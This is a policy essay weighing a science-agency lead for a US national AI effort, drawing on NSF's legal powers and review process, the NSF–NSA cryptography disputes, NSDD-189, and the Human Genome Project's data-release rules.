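# Civilian Science Agencies and Open Research as a Model for a National AI Effort

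## What a science-agency lead would mean

A national AI effort is a programme in which a government develops advanced artificial intelligence (AI) itself, or directs the people who do, instead of leaving the work to private companies. The United States has run large technical efforts under both military and civilian bodies. The Army built the first atomic bombs, a civilian commission took over the bomb laboratories after the war, and another civilian agency, NASA, landed people on the Moon. If the country set up a national AI effort, the candidates to run it would range from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to the civilian bodies that pay for university science.

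A science-agency lead would put a civilian research body in charge, not a military, intelligence or regulatory one. Outside experts would rate proposals, universities would do much of the work, and researchers would usually publish their findings. A military lead would be more likely to hire contractors, vet their staff and classify the results. The strength of this contrast depends on which science body leads, because the obvious candidates do very different jobs. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) coordinates agencies, and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared facility.

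### A funder, a coordinator and a shared facility

NSF pays for research, mostly at universities, and does little itself. It reports spending over $700 million a year on AI. The web page that gives this figure, *Super Intelligence*, uses the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 prescribed for AI. The U.S. Congress gave NSF broad funding powers in the *National Science Foundation Act of 1950*. NSF may make grants, contracts or "other arrangements" with organisations and individuals at home or abroad, buy and hold property, spend money that other agencies transfer to it, and hire technical staff outside the ordinary civil-service pay scales. The President can direct it to support applied research on national problems.

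Under the same Act, NSF "shall not, itself, operate any laboratories or pilot plants," a clause that matters more for a national AI effort than any of the above. NSF could pay for a data centre, and probably own one, but a university, a company or another agency would have to run it. Congress also told NSF to avoid "undue concentration" of research. That aim is hard to reconcile with training frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their day, because it takes a large amount of compute (processing power) controlled by very few organisations.

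The law allows more secrecy than NSF's reputation suggests. National security work that NSF supports at another agency's request must be unclassified. But when the Pentagon funds defence research through NSF, the Secretary of Defense sets the security rules and may restrict access to information. NSF may do the same for other defence-related research. It also has authority to publish results only as far as is "consistent with the national interest". NSF's openness therefore seems to rest at least as much on custom and the conditions it attaches to awards as on statute.

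OSTP, which Congress established in 1976, advises the President and has almost no money to give out. It works through memoranda and meetings. Each year it sets research priorities with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and agencies are expected to plan around them. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), NSF's acting head described the agency's direction as consistent with the latest priorities. The data-sharing rules in NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) stem from an OSTP memorandum on "Gold Standard Science". OSTP can also convene agency heads, as it did for a "Golden Age Summit" at which NASA announced two new programmes. An OSTP lead would leave the work, staff and budgets with other agencies, and the force of its orders would depend on the President's support.

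Accounts differ on whether the White House does more than coordinate. Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, told a House committee that the White House is not involved in choosing which proposals NSF funds. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* quotes a May 2025 message in which an affiliate of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of grants to end. A White House spokesperson responded that Kratsios had been speaking for OSTP. The message is about cancelling grants, not choosing them, and does not identify OSTP as the list's author.

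NAIRR is a programme that NSF leads, not an agency, so its only legal powers are those of the agencies behind it. It gives researchers compute, data and AI models. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025), in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, noted that Congress had neither fully authorised nor fully funded it, and NSF still describes it as a pilot. A national effort led by NAIRR would mainly support researchers' own projects, because its managers can decide who gets machine time but have no staff of engineers whom they could order to build a particular system.

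It is possible to support science agencies without wanting them to lead a national AI effort. Taufer and colleagues want sustained federal money for basic AI research and wide access to computing, but they write that the government cannot and should not try to compete with private industry. They favour a broad portfolio of research that companies have little reason to pay for. A federal laboratory's race to build a frontier model would be a different project with different needs.

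### From solicitation to award

NSF chooses what to fund by merit review, in which outside experts rate proposals and NSF staff make the decisions. The process usually begins with a solicitation, a public call for proposals, and NSF gives applicants at least 90 days to prepare. A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator at NSF, checks that each proposal is complete and follows the rules. NSF may return a proposal without review if it fails this check.

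Next the programme officer picks reviewers and checks for conflicts of interest. The reviewers may write separately, meet as a panel, or do both. They judge a proposal's intellectual merit (what it would add to knowledge) and its broader impacts (how it might benefit society). Under an earlier edition of NSF's rules, three to ten people from outside the agency usually reviewed each proposal. Since 8 December 2025 NSF has required only two reviewers, one of whom may be on its own staff, so one outside reviewer is now enough. Programme officers can still use more. According to University of Utah guidance, the changes are meant to give programme officers more flexibility and speed up awards in fiscal year 2026.

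The reviewers' ratings are advisory. NSF tells applicants that it may decline a proposal that every reviewer rated "excellent" and fund one with lower ratings, because the programme officer also weighs risk, gaps in the field and the projects NSF already supports. The officer then recommends an award or a refusal, and the division director generally gives the final scientific approval. NSF tries to let applicants know within six months. A separate division then reviews the business, financial and policy aspects, which generally takes up to 30 days for universities, and only a grants and agreements officer there can commit government money. If every stage meets its target, the process takes about ten months from solicitation to signed award. Applicants receive anonymised reviews, and rejected applicants can ask NSF to reconsider or submit a substantially revised proposal.

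NSF can fund urgent research faster through RAPID awards because its staff review the proposals without outside reviewers. But these awards are limited to $300,000 and one year.

Final authority over grants is less settled than this sequence implies. In May 2026 OMB proposed giving political appointees approval power over federal grants. NSF planned to align its rules with the proposal but then backed off, van Deelen reported in November in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026). In *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), FASEB thanked NSF for removing the OMB language from its draft guide and noted that NSF would return to the matter once the government-wide rules are final.

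The award usually takes one of two forms. Under a grant, NSF pays for a project and mostly lets the researchers run it. Under a cooperative agreement, a university or other body runs a facility or large project, and NSF staff stay involved by, for example, approving plans and reviewing progress. The gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, which Caltech and MIT operate with NSF money, works this way. A national AI facility under NSF would most likely do the same, since the ban on running laboratories leaves few other options. This arrangement adds some time before the award and lengthens the chain of command afterwards, because NSF officials have to act through an operator whose staff they do not employ.

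Stone concedes that some scientific goals need institutions with full-time interdisciplinary teams, engineering capacity and active local management. NSF announced its X-Labs initiative in May 2026 to support such organisations for a limited time and a defined objective. NSF is trying to fill the gap by funding new institutions, so its own role as funder does not change.

### Publication and replication

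Once the work is under way, NSF's award conditions promote disclosure. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026) requires researchers to deposit the accepted manuscript of a paper in a public repository by the day of publication; the agency used to allow a twelve-month delay. They must also share the data behind the paper at that point, unless they justified an exception in the data plan submitted with their proposal. NSF expects them to share software and other supporting materials within a reasonable time. The purpose is to let other researchers repeat the analysis and check whether the result holds.

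These rules fit AI awkwardly. NSF's list of things to share includes data, samples, software and inventions, but not model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run and alter a trained model. Its grounds for an exception include privacy, the validity of results and the legitimate interests of investigators. They do not include danger from misuse, though the list is only illustrative. An NSF-led effort would have to decide early whether weights count as results that must be shared.

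Replication also needs equipment. Taufer and colleagues cite a reported cost of over $100 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Few university groups could repeat an experiment on that scale, even if its builders described it fully. They add that independent evaluation of a company's model requires access to the platform it runs on, which large companies have little incentive to give to possible competitors. A shared facility such as NAIRR could supply some of the computing, but it could not by itself compel anyone to hand over a model.

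### Bush, Kilgore and the Atomic Energy Commission

The American model of open, publicly funded university science dates from the end of the Second World War. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had directed wartime research for President Roosevelt, proposed a national research foundation in his 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier*. He wanted it to focus on basic research and to be controlled by scientists and other experts. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia proposed a rival foundation that would also support applied research and have a strong mandate to plan and coordinate. Representatives of business, labour, farmers and consumers would share in its control. Kilgore also wanted the public to have wider rights to publicly funded inventions.

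In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to Bush's design, under which part-time board members would in effect have chosen the foundation's director. President Truman vetoed it that August, objecting that people who did not answer to the President would be spending public money and making national policy. Under the compromise Act he signed on 10 May 1950, the President appoints the director and the 24 other members of the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies. In the original text, reproduced in NSF (2023), Congress required board members to have records of distinguished service and asked the President to consider names from the National Academy of Sciences and university associations, though he did not have to accept them. The director now serves a six-year term "unless sooner removed by the President". Scientists gained a large say in how NSF spends its money, but the law never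 gave them the independence Bush had sought.

Congress had meanwhile created a very different civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Army's bomb project to the Commission, which was led by five civilians. Scientists had campaigned hard for civilian control, and they got it along with secrecy rules stricter than ordinary classification. The Act restricted information on making atomic weapons and on producing and using the material for them, which it called "restricted data". Such information was "born secret", meaning that it was restricted as soon as it existed, without any official having to decide that it should be. Universities were part of this system too, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos under contract.

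Secrecy in nuclear research began with the scientists themselves. Mark and Scher (2025) recount in *Governing AI R&D* that the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues withheld results from journals before the Army's project existed. One unpublished measurement indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Conversely, the Navy was a leading sponsor of unclassified university research in the late 1940s. Who controls a programme and who may read its results are separate decisions, so a civilian AI agency could end up fully open or fully secret.

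The atomic precedent would be hard to copy in full. Mark and Scher regard the atomic energy law as a reasonable model for classifying AI research, but expect a court to treat such a scheme as a prior restraint, a ban on speech in advance. American courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think that constitutional protection for speech probably covers model algorithms but not weights, which would let the government restrict weights while papers circulate freely. The Supreme Court has not settled the point. The constitutional problem is also smaller inside a government project, which can require its staff to sign secrecy agreements.

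### Four points of comparison

The case for a science-agency lead, and the case against it, can be tested on four points.

- Outside scrutiny (examination by people who do not answer to those who produced the work): supporters expect expert review, university partners and published results to expose errors that the builders would miss or hide. Critics reply that reviewers judge a proposal before the work starts and may never examine the finished system.

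- Security: supporters argue that open work reveals weaknesses early and attracts able researchers whom a clearance system would shut out. Critics doubt that universities could protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service, and nobody can recall weights once a thief has copied them.

- Speed: supporters hold that many groups sharing their results will learn faster than one closed team. Critics expect solicitations, review panels and yearly budgets to lag behind a technology that changes within months.

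- Operational capacity (the staff, authority, facilities and money to build and run a large system): supporters point to the observatories and supercomputers that universities already operate with NSF funding. Critics answer that an agency with no laboratories of its own has little practice in directing a large engineering workforce towards a single product.

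## The dispute between NSF and the NSA over cryptography research

From 1975 to 1982, NSF and the National Security Agency (NSA) disputed who should fund and vet university research on cryptography, the science of encoding messages so that outsiders cannot read them. The NSA deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own, and for decades almost no one else in the United States worked in the field. By the mid-1970s, banks and government departments were sending sensitive data between computers, and university scientists had begun to design ciphers to protect it. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*, the agency had "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified",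 although it accepted that the two men had not used classified material.

### The NSA's claim over funding

In June 1975 an NSF grantee who also worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography research. Weingarten held up new grants in the field while he checked. Within a week NSF's lawyers replied that they could find no such law and that the NSA's legal office knew of none.

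Two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, raised the matter again in April 1977. By Weingarten's account, they suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency "control" over cryptographic work. He answered that NSF had already looked into this and found no directive that covered research, and they remarked that they would have to get a law passed. NSF agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, but Weingarten would not accept secret reviews of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why". Corry then thanked NSF for agreeing to consider the "security implications" of grant applications. John Pasta, who ran the NSF division, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this. He later wrote to Corry that NSF would treat the NSA's comments like any other review, so they would go into the file and applicants could ask for copies. Merit review gave NSF a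 practical defence, because the NSA could object to a proposal only with reasons that the applicant could read.

That July Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that was about to hold a symposium with several cryptography papers. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that Meyer warned of possible prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act, on the theory that telling foreigners about a technology amounts to exporting it. The theory was plausible, since officials have used the export rules to restrict academic work even at open meetings inside the United States, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Some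 professors presented their graduate students' papers so that their universities would stand behind the work legally, and the government took no action.

Senate staff investigated and published their findings in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978). They concluded that Meyer had acted on his own and that the NSA had not pressed NSF to refuse grants. They also thought that vague federal rules created uncertainty that harmed scholarly work.

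Researchers had some reason to be wary. In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described its principles to anyone but federal agents. A group of inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The government withdrew both orders within months, after protests. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director since 1977, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the scrambler order himself after his reviewers disagreed about it, because he thought doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security.

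Inman made the NSA's case in public, which no director had done before. He told the journal *Science* in 1978 that the agency would like powers like those of the Atomic Energy Commission, whose "born secret" rule covered private as well as government research. In a speech the following January he gave two reasons. Published work on codebreaking could prompt foreign governments to replace ciphers the NSA could read, and academics might stumble on the principles behind American ciphers and expose them. He did not want to stop all private research. He said he could not give details without revealing secrets, so his audience could not judge how large the danger was.

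In May 1978, the Justice Department advised the White House that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on private scientists' cryptographic ideas. It thought a narrower system of prepublication review might be lawful if it had precise rules and proper safeguards. Inman disagreed with the opinion and did not consider it binding on his agency.

### Adleman's grant and the Public Cryptography Study Group

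In September 1978 NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested to Inman that the NSA start a small programme of unclassified university research, worth perhaps $2–3 million a year. He added that NSF could often cut back in a field that another agency supported. Inman found the idea "most attractive". Atkinson hoped to prevent future conflicts, but the plan would also have let an intelligence agency choose which cryptographers received money.

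The conflict came in August 1980, when an NSF official telephoned Leonard Adleman, a theoretical computer scientist at MIT and the University of Southern California, and told him that NSF would not fund parts of his proposal because of an "interagency matter". Inman called the next day to explain that the NSA wanted to pay for the work. Adleman refused, saying that he had applied to NSF and worried about what would happen if the NSA tried to classify his results. Inman's reasons, as recorded, differ somewhat. He told *Science* that the proposals by Adleman and his colleague Ronald Rivest looked like good ones to start the NSA's programme with. In his letters to NSF, as Wallerstein summarises them, he wrote that the NSA believed open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security.

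NSF funded Adleman in December 1980 on the new condition that he report any result that might need classification and hold back publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. NSF could not classify anything itself, so it would have had to pass the material to an agency that could. MIT objected to this wording, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. NSF and MIT negotiated milder terms, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letters. The delay probably did him little harm, since *Science* reported that he had applied for renewal a year early by mistake.

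NSF kept its right to fund cryptography, but it depended on the NSA for expert advice on what was sensitive. Senate staff reported that NSF regarded the NSA as the only place in government with real competence in the field. An NSF-led AI effort could face the same difficulty if the people best able to judge whether a result is dangerous worked for an intelligence agency or a company.

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, sought a general solution. In 1980 it used NSF money to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. The group's nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, in part because none of them had sought a security clearance for the task, so they could not assess how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 they proposed a voluntary trial. The NSA would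 invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return the manuscripts promptly with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and would explain those requests as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even then, neither the author nor the journal would have to comply.

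Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one. He also expected the NSA to cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised security concerns about two, and both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. These figures are encouraging, but they don't include papers that authors chose not to send. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" result might slip past. Wallerstein thought the scheme was workable because of unusual conditions: a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other, fewer than 100 papers a year, few problem cases, and a government reviewer that understood the subject. AI research meets almost none of these conditions. A single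 large AI conference now accepts thousands of papers, and review before publication has proved difficult even in much smaller fields, such as bird flu research.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

The Defense Department and NSF paid for a broader study by the National Academy of Sciences, which a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, completed in 1982. The panel concluded that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss. It recommended openness for most university research and classification only where secrecy was necessary. It would accept limited restrictions short of classification for a small grey area in between, where a technology moved quickly from the laboratory to military use.

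President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must use classification. It must decide whether to classify before it makes an award, and it must review its awards periodically. Otherwise the government may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Read strictly, the directive rules out conditions like the sixty-day hold in Adleman's grant.

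A *Physics Today* editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, welcomed the directive as a milestone. A more sceptical article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, found a loophole in the text and its covering memorandum. The exception for statutes is certainly wide, because it covers any restriction that Congress enacts.

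The directive's definition of fundamental research may matter more for a national AI effort than the exception. The definition excludes industrial development, design and production, and training a frontier model is probably closer to product development than to basic science. A government could also classify the whole project before making the first award and still comply with the directive. The directive therefore gives strong protection to a professor's paper on learning algorithms but does little to protect the system that a national laboratory would build.

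NSDD-189 still seems to be in force. Writing on the President's behalf in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*, Rice (2001) answered concerns about export controls and called open basic research the key to American technological leadership. In *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, published in March 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described the directive as "still-current" but warned that its premise was under pressure. Export regulations still exempt fundamental research that its authors intend to publish, provided they have accepted no restrictions on it for national security or commercial reasons.

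The pressure is mainly on researchers' choice of partners. Congress has barred the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, from paying universities for fundamental research done in collaboration with institutions on a list of security concerns. The list had 130 entries by August 2026, most of them Chinese, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). That month the department ordered universities to audit their foreign collaborations or risk losing federal research money. The American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), also from August, describes American research as open but promises automated vetting of proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects.

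These measures leave researchers free to publish, and the ban on collaborations fits within NSDD-189's exception because it comes from a statute. But they narrow the openness the directive was meant to protect. Although Chinese scientists may still read American papers, an American university may lose its funding if its researchers write one with them. The directive is only a presidential order, so a president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

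### What public testing found

Supporters of open research often cite cryptography as proof that publication makes a technology safer. The knapsack cipher that Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published in 1978 is one of the clearest examples.

The cipher is based on the puzzle of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. This is easy if each number is larger than the sum of those before it, as in 2, 3, 7, 14. To make 23, one must take 14, then 7, then 2. The owner of the cipher disguises such a list by multiplying each number by, say, 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 31. The resulting list, 20, 30, 8, 16, is public. To send the bits 1011, a sender adds the first, third and fourth numbers and transmits 44. The owner multiplies 44 by 28, which undoes the multiplication by 10, and takes the remainder after division by 31 again. This gives 23, and the owner uses the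 easy list to recover the message. An eavesdropper sees only the disguised list and the total, and with hundreds of large numbers the puzzle looked hopeless.

In 1982 Adi Shamir broke the Merkle-Hellman knapsack cipher. He found an efficient way to compute a multiplier and divisor that turned the public list of numbers back into one that made decryption easy. An eavesdropper could use any such pair, not just the owner's. Ernest Brickell broke a strengthened version two years later. Outsiders had found a fatal flaw within a few years, before the cipher came into wide use. A closed team might have found it too, but an organisation that had already adopted the cipher would have had less reason to look for the flaw and more reason to keep quiet about it.

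The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a less clear example. The National Bureau of Standards adopted this IBM cipher for unclassified government data in 1977 and published its full workings. A user protects a message with a key of 56 binary digits, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Anyone can break the cipher by trying every key, but the Bureau's officials said this would take 17,000 years on their existing machines.

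In 1977 Diffie and Hellman made a different estimate, based on a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It would test 10^12 keys a second and try all 2^56 in about 20 hours, finding the right key after ten hours on average. They put the cost at about $20 million, which was too much for a criminal but which a large intelligence service could easily afford. Other experts disagreed. Senate staff reported that most participants at a 1976 workshop had expected such a machine to take two to ten years to build and at least six months to search the keys, though one had argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

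In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine tested around 90 billion keys a second and found the right one after trying only about a quarter of all possible keys, which was somewhat lucky. Trying them all would have taken about nine days.

Diffie and Hellman were right that the key was too short to last. But the Senate staff's experts had mostly called DES adequate for at least five to ten years, and the public demonstration came 21 years after its adoption, so it does not prove them wrong. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows whether one of them built such a machine earlier. Publication let outsiders calculate the weakness before the standard took effect, but the government still kept the key at 56 binary digits and did not adopt a replacement standard until 2001.

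DES also offers evidence in favor of secrecy. The NSA persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, which weakened the cipher, but it also gave indirect help with the S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data. IBM would not publish all its design criteria, because the NSA had asked it to keep secret some of what testing had revealed. Critics suspected a hidden trapdoor. Around 1990 Shamir and Eli Biham published a powerful new method of attack, which DES resisted unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM explained in 1994 that the designers had known of the method since 1974 and had built the tables to withstand it. Experts working in secret were about fifteen years ahead of those publishing openly, and the public could not tell which of the NSA's contributions strengthened the cipher and which weakened it.

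Openness probably made civilian ciphers safer, mostly by eliminating bad designs before people relied on them. It is harder to say whether openness made the United States safer, because only classified records would show the losses that Inman feared.

### A cipher's key and a model's weights

A cipher can remain secure after its design is published if it follows a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, set out in 1883. He argued that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy has captured the whole system, so long as the key is secret. Keys are short and easy to change. Millions of people could use DES and read its specification without being able to read one another's messages, and a user who lost a key could choose a new one.

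When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, no such secret remains. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further and remove the refusals. Outsiders who find a flaw may help the developer improve the next version, but copies of the old one remain in circulation. Open weights let researchers study a model in detail, which is a large part of the case for the open models that NSF funds, but they also let people who want to misuse the model do the same.

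The best reply is that a national effort could be open without releasing its model's weights. It could publish its methods and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it fails) and keep the weights secret, as a cipher user does with a key. It could also let chosen outsiders examine the model, an arrangement known as structured access. Researchers could then find mistakes in the reasoning, and at least some of them could check the results against the model itself. This would preserve much of what public testing achieved in cryptography, although the builders would decide who gets access, whereas anyone could try to break DES.

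Keeping a model's weights secret still gives less protection than keeping a key secret. If a thief copies the weights, the developer cannot quickly switch to new ones, since training a replacement may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the thief keeps the old model anyway. Published training methods also let a rival with enough compute produce weights of its own, whereas knowing how DES works does not help anyone work out a particular user's key. Mark and Scher, who see a case for classifying AI research, write that if chips are the fissile material of the future, "algorithmic advances are the nuclear science".

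Most AI research carries no such danger, so classifying it would go too far, and would hide errors along with secrets. But the objection is strong for methods that sharply reduce the cost of building a dangerous system. The case for publication is strongest for evaluations and safety research, weaker for training methods, and weakest for the weights of a dangerous model. NSDD-189 makes it awkward for a science agency to act on these differences, because the agency is supposed to choose between classification and freedom to publish before it makes the award, when nobody knows what the researchers will find.

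## The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was a publicly funded effort to sequence human DNA, which means reading its roughly 3 billion chemical letters in order. Two US agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for most of it. Laboratories in six countries took part. The project is probably the strongest precedent for a national AI effort under a science agency, because it was large, released its data almost at once and spent its last years in a race with a private company.

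Unlike NSF, NIH has its own laboratories, but it spent most of the project's money outside them, mainly at universities. The usual estimate of the American cost is $3 billion. *Managing “Big Science”* (Lambright, 2002) gives yearly figures for the two agencies that rise from $28 million in 1988 to $434 million in 2002. Only a small part of the money went to sequencing human DNA. The rest paid for maps of the chromosomes, the genomes of other organisms such as yeast and the mouse, new technology, and research on ethics.

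### The Energy Department and NIH

The Energy Department, which now has a large AI programme called the Genesis Mission, started a genome initiative before NIH did. In September 1986 Charles DeLisi, the head of its health research office, moved $5.3 million of its budget into the initiative. The department had long studied how radiation affects human health, and its national laboratories were used to big projects but had less nuclear work than before. Many university biologists were dismayed, and one called the plan "a scheme for unemployed bomb makers". NIH had held back while scientists argued over whether the project was worth doing. Critics thought it was closer to data-gathering than to science and would take money from small laboratories. In Lambright's account, the Energy Department's move pushed NIH to act.

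In 1988 a panel of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, endorsed the project and recommended $200 million a year in new funding. It wanted a single lead agency but firmly opposed giving the work to one or a few large centres. NIH opened a genome office that October. Jordan, in *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project*, recalls moving into an attic with her secretary, two empty desks, a pad of paper and a pen. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, became the office's director.

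The two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding that autumn. Human Genome News' *1988 Memorandum Sets Foundation for Interagency Cooperation* (1990) describes an agreement to coordinate through regular meetings of a joint subcommittee. The subcommittee later set up working groups on mapping, computing and ethics. Later plans and budgets divided the work between the agencies. By 1990 the Energy Department had centres at its Berkeley, Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories, which worked mostly on maps and new technology. NIH planned 10 to 20 centres, each with a defined task such as mapping one chromosome. The joint plan gave NIH about twice as much money as the Energy Department, and Watson's fame helped make NIH the lead agency in practice, though neither agency could give the other orders.

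### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda at the Wellcome Trust's invitation to plan the sequencing of human DNA. John Sulston, who ran the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis proposed that laboratories release their data every day, as the two already did in their joint work on the genome of a roundworm. The American agencies' existing rule allowed laboratories to keep data to themselves for six months. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of daily release to the small community of worm researchers, who shared unfinished results to catch errors and avoid duplicating work.

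Participants at the meeting agreed that large centres should automatically release unfinished stretches of more than 1,000 letters on their own websites, "preferably daily", and send finished sequences to the public databases immediately. Funders had made daily release mandatory in formal policies by early 1998, though scientists usually remember the original agreement as a 24-hour rule.

Some prominent scientists objected. Maynard Olson, a leading mapper of the yeast genome, boycotted the meeting and later said that a laboratory needed more than a day to tell whether its machines were working. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a private non-profit institute, argued in *Science* that researchers should be cautious about releasing unreviewed data. Sulston answered that the daily release was preliminary, that people could ignore it, and that it did not affect the quality of the finished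 sequence.

Daily release also made it harder to patent genes, because nobody can claim a sequence as new once it is public. NIH itself had applied in 1991 for patents on gene fragments that Venter had identified while working there. Watson opposed the applications, fell out with NIH's director and resigned in 1992, and the next director abandoned the applications. The scientists in Bermuda did not want to prevent all patents, and many hoped that free data would lead to patentable inventions by people who had worked out what a gene does.

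The principles had no legal force, so enforcing them depended on funding and membership in the project. NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for about 90 per cent of the human sequencing, and scientists in Germany, France and Japan had to obtain exceptions to their own countries' policies to stay in the project. Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson write in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* that they and their colleagues on NIH's staff credited a laboratory only with DNA letters that it had placed in a public database and that met an accuracy standard of one error in 10,000. A centre that held back its data therefore got no credit for it when NIH reviewed its funding. Everyone could also see who was behind, which the director of the Energy Department's sequencing institute called "punishment by public humiliation".

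### The answer to Celera

The project first mapped each chromosome, so that scientists knew where each piece of DNA belonged, and then sequenced the pieces. Venter preferred a faster method called shotgun sequencing, in which a laboratory breaks the DNA into thousands of random fragments, reads each one, and uses a computer to join them where they overlap. In 1994 he asked NIH for money to try this on a bacterium. NIH refused because it did not think the method would work well. In May 1995, after 13 months' work, his team announced the complete 1.8-million-letter genome of a bacterium.

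Sulston and Waterston had also pressed NIH in 1994 to begin large-scale human sequencing two or three years earlier than its staff had expected. NIH chose pilot projects instead. In May 1998, when the public project had sequenced about 4 per cent of the human genome, Venter announced that a new company, Celera, would sequence all of it within three years for $300 million. Celera planned to sell access to its data.

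Within days, the Wellcome Trust said it would double its support for the Sanger Centre's work, to $330 million, so that the centre could do a third of the sequencing. Its representatives also offered to lead the public effort if NIH withdrew. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, proposed that the project aim first for a rough draft covering 90 per cent of the genome. That summer the sequencing centres tested the idea on regions of their choice. Biologists who tried the draft data found them useful, though less so than a finished sequence. Nearly everyone involved accepted a draft as long as the project still promised to finish the sequence.

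In October 1998 the project's leaders published a new plan that called for a working draft by the end of 2001 and a finished sequence in 2003 instead of 2005, according to The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*. Within six months they had moved the draft deadline up again, to spring 2000, as Russo wrote in *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*.

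Collins also concentrated the work in fewer centres. Sixteen were able to sequence human DNA, but NIH now gave most of its sequencing money to three: Washington University, Baylor College of Medicine and the Whitehead Institute, which is affiliated with MIT. NIH's advisory council spent eight hours over two days on the plan, longer than it has spent on any other. The three centres, the Sanger Centre and the Energy Department's Joint Genome Institute formed a group known as the G-5, which was to do 85 per cent of the sequencing. The National Research Council had warned against a very similar arrangement ten years earlier.

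By 1999 NIH funded the large sequencing centres through cooperative agreements instead of ordinary grants. Under an ordinary NIH grant, scientists can change their own goals, and reviewers judge the results when they apply for more money. NIH staff needed permission from the director's office for each cooperative agreement. Scientists still competed for the money and outside experts still reviewed their applications, but after the award the relationship was much closer to that of a manager and a contractor. Each award had numerical targets, and staff could raise or cut a centre's funding during the award depending on whether it met them.

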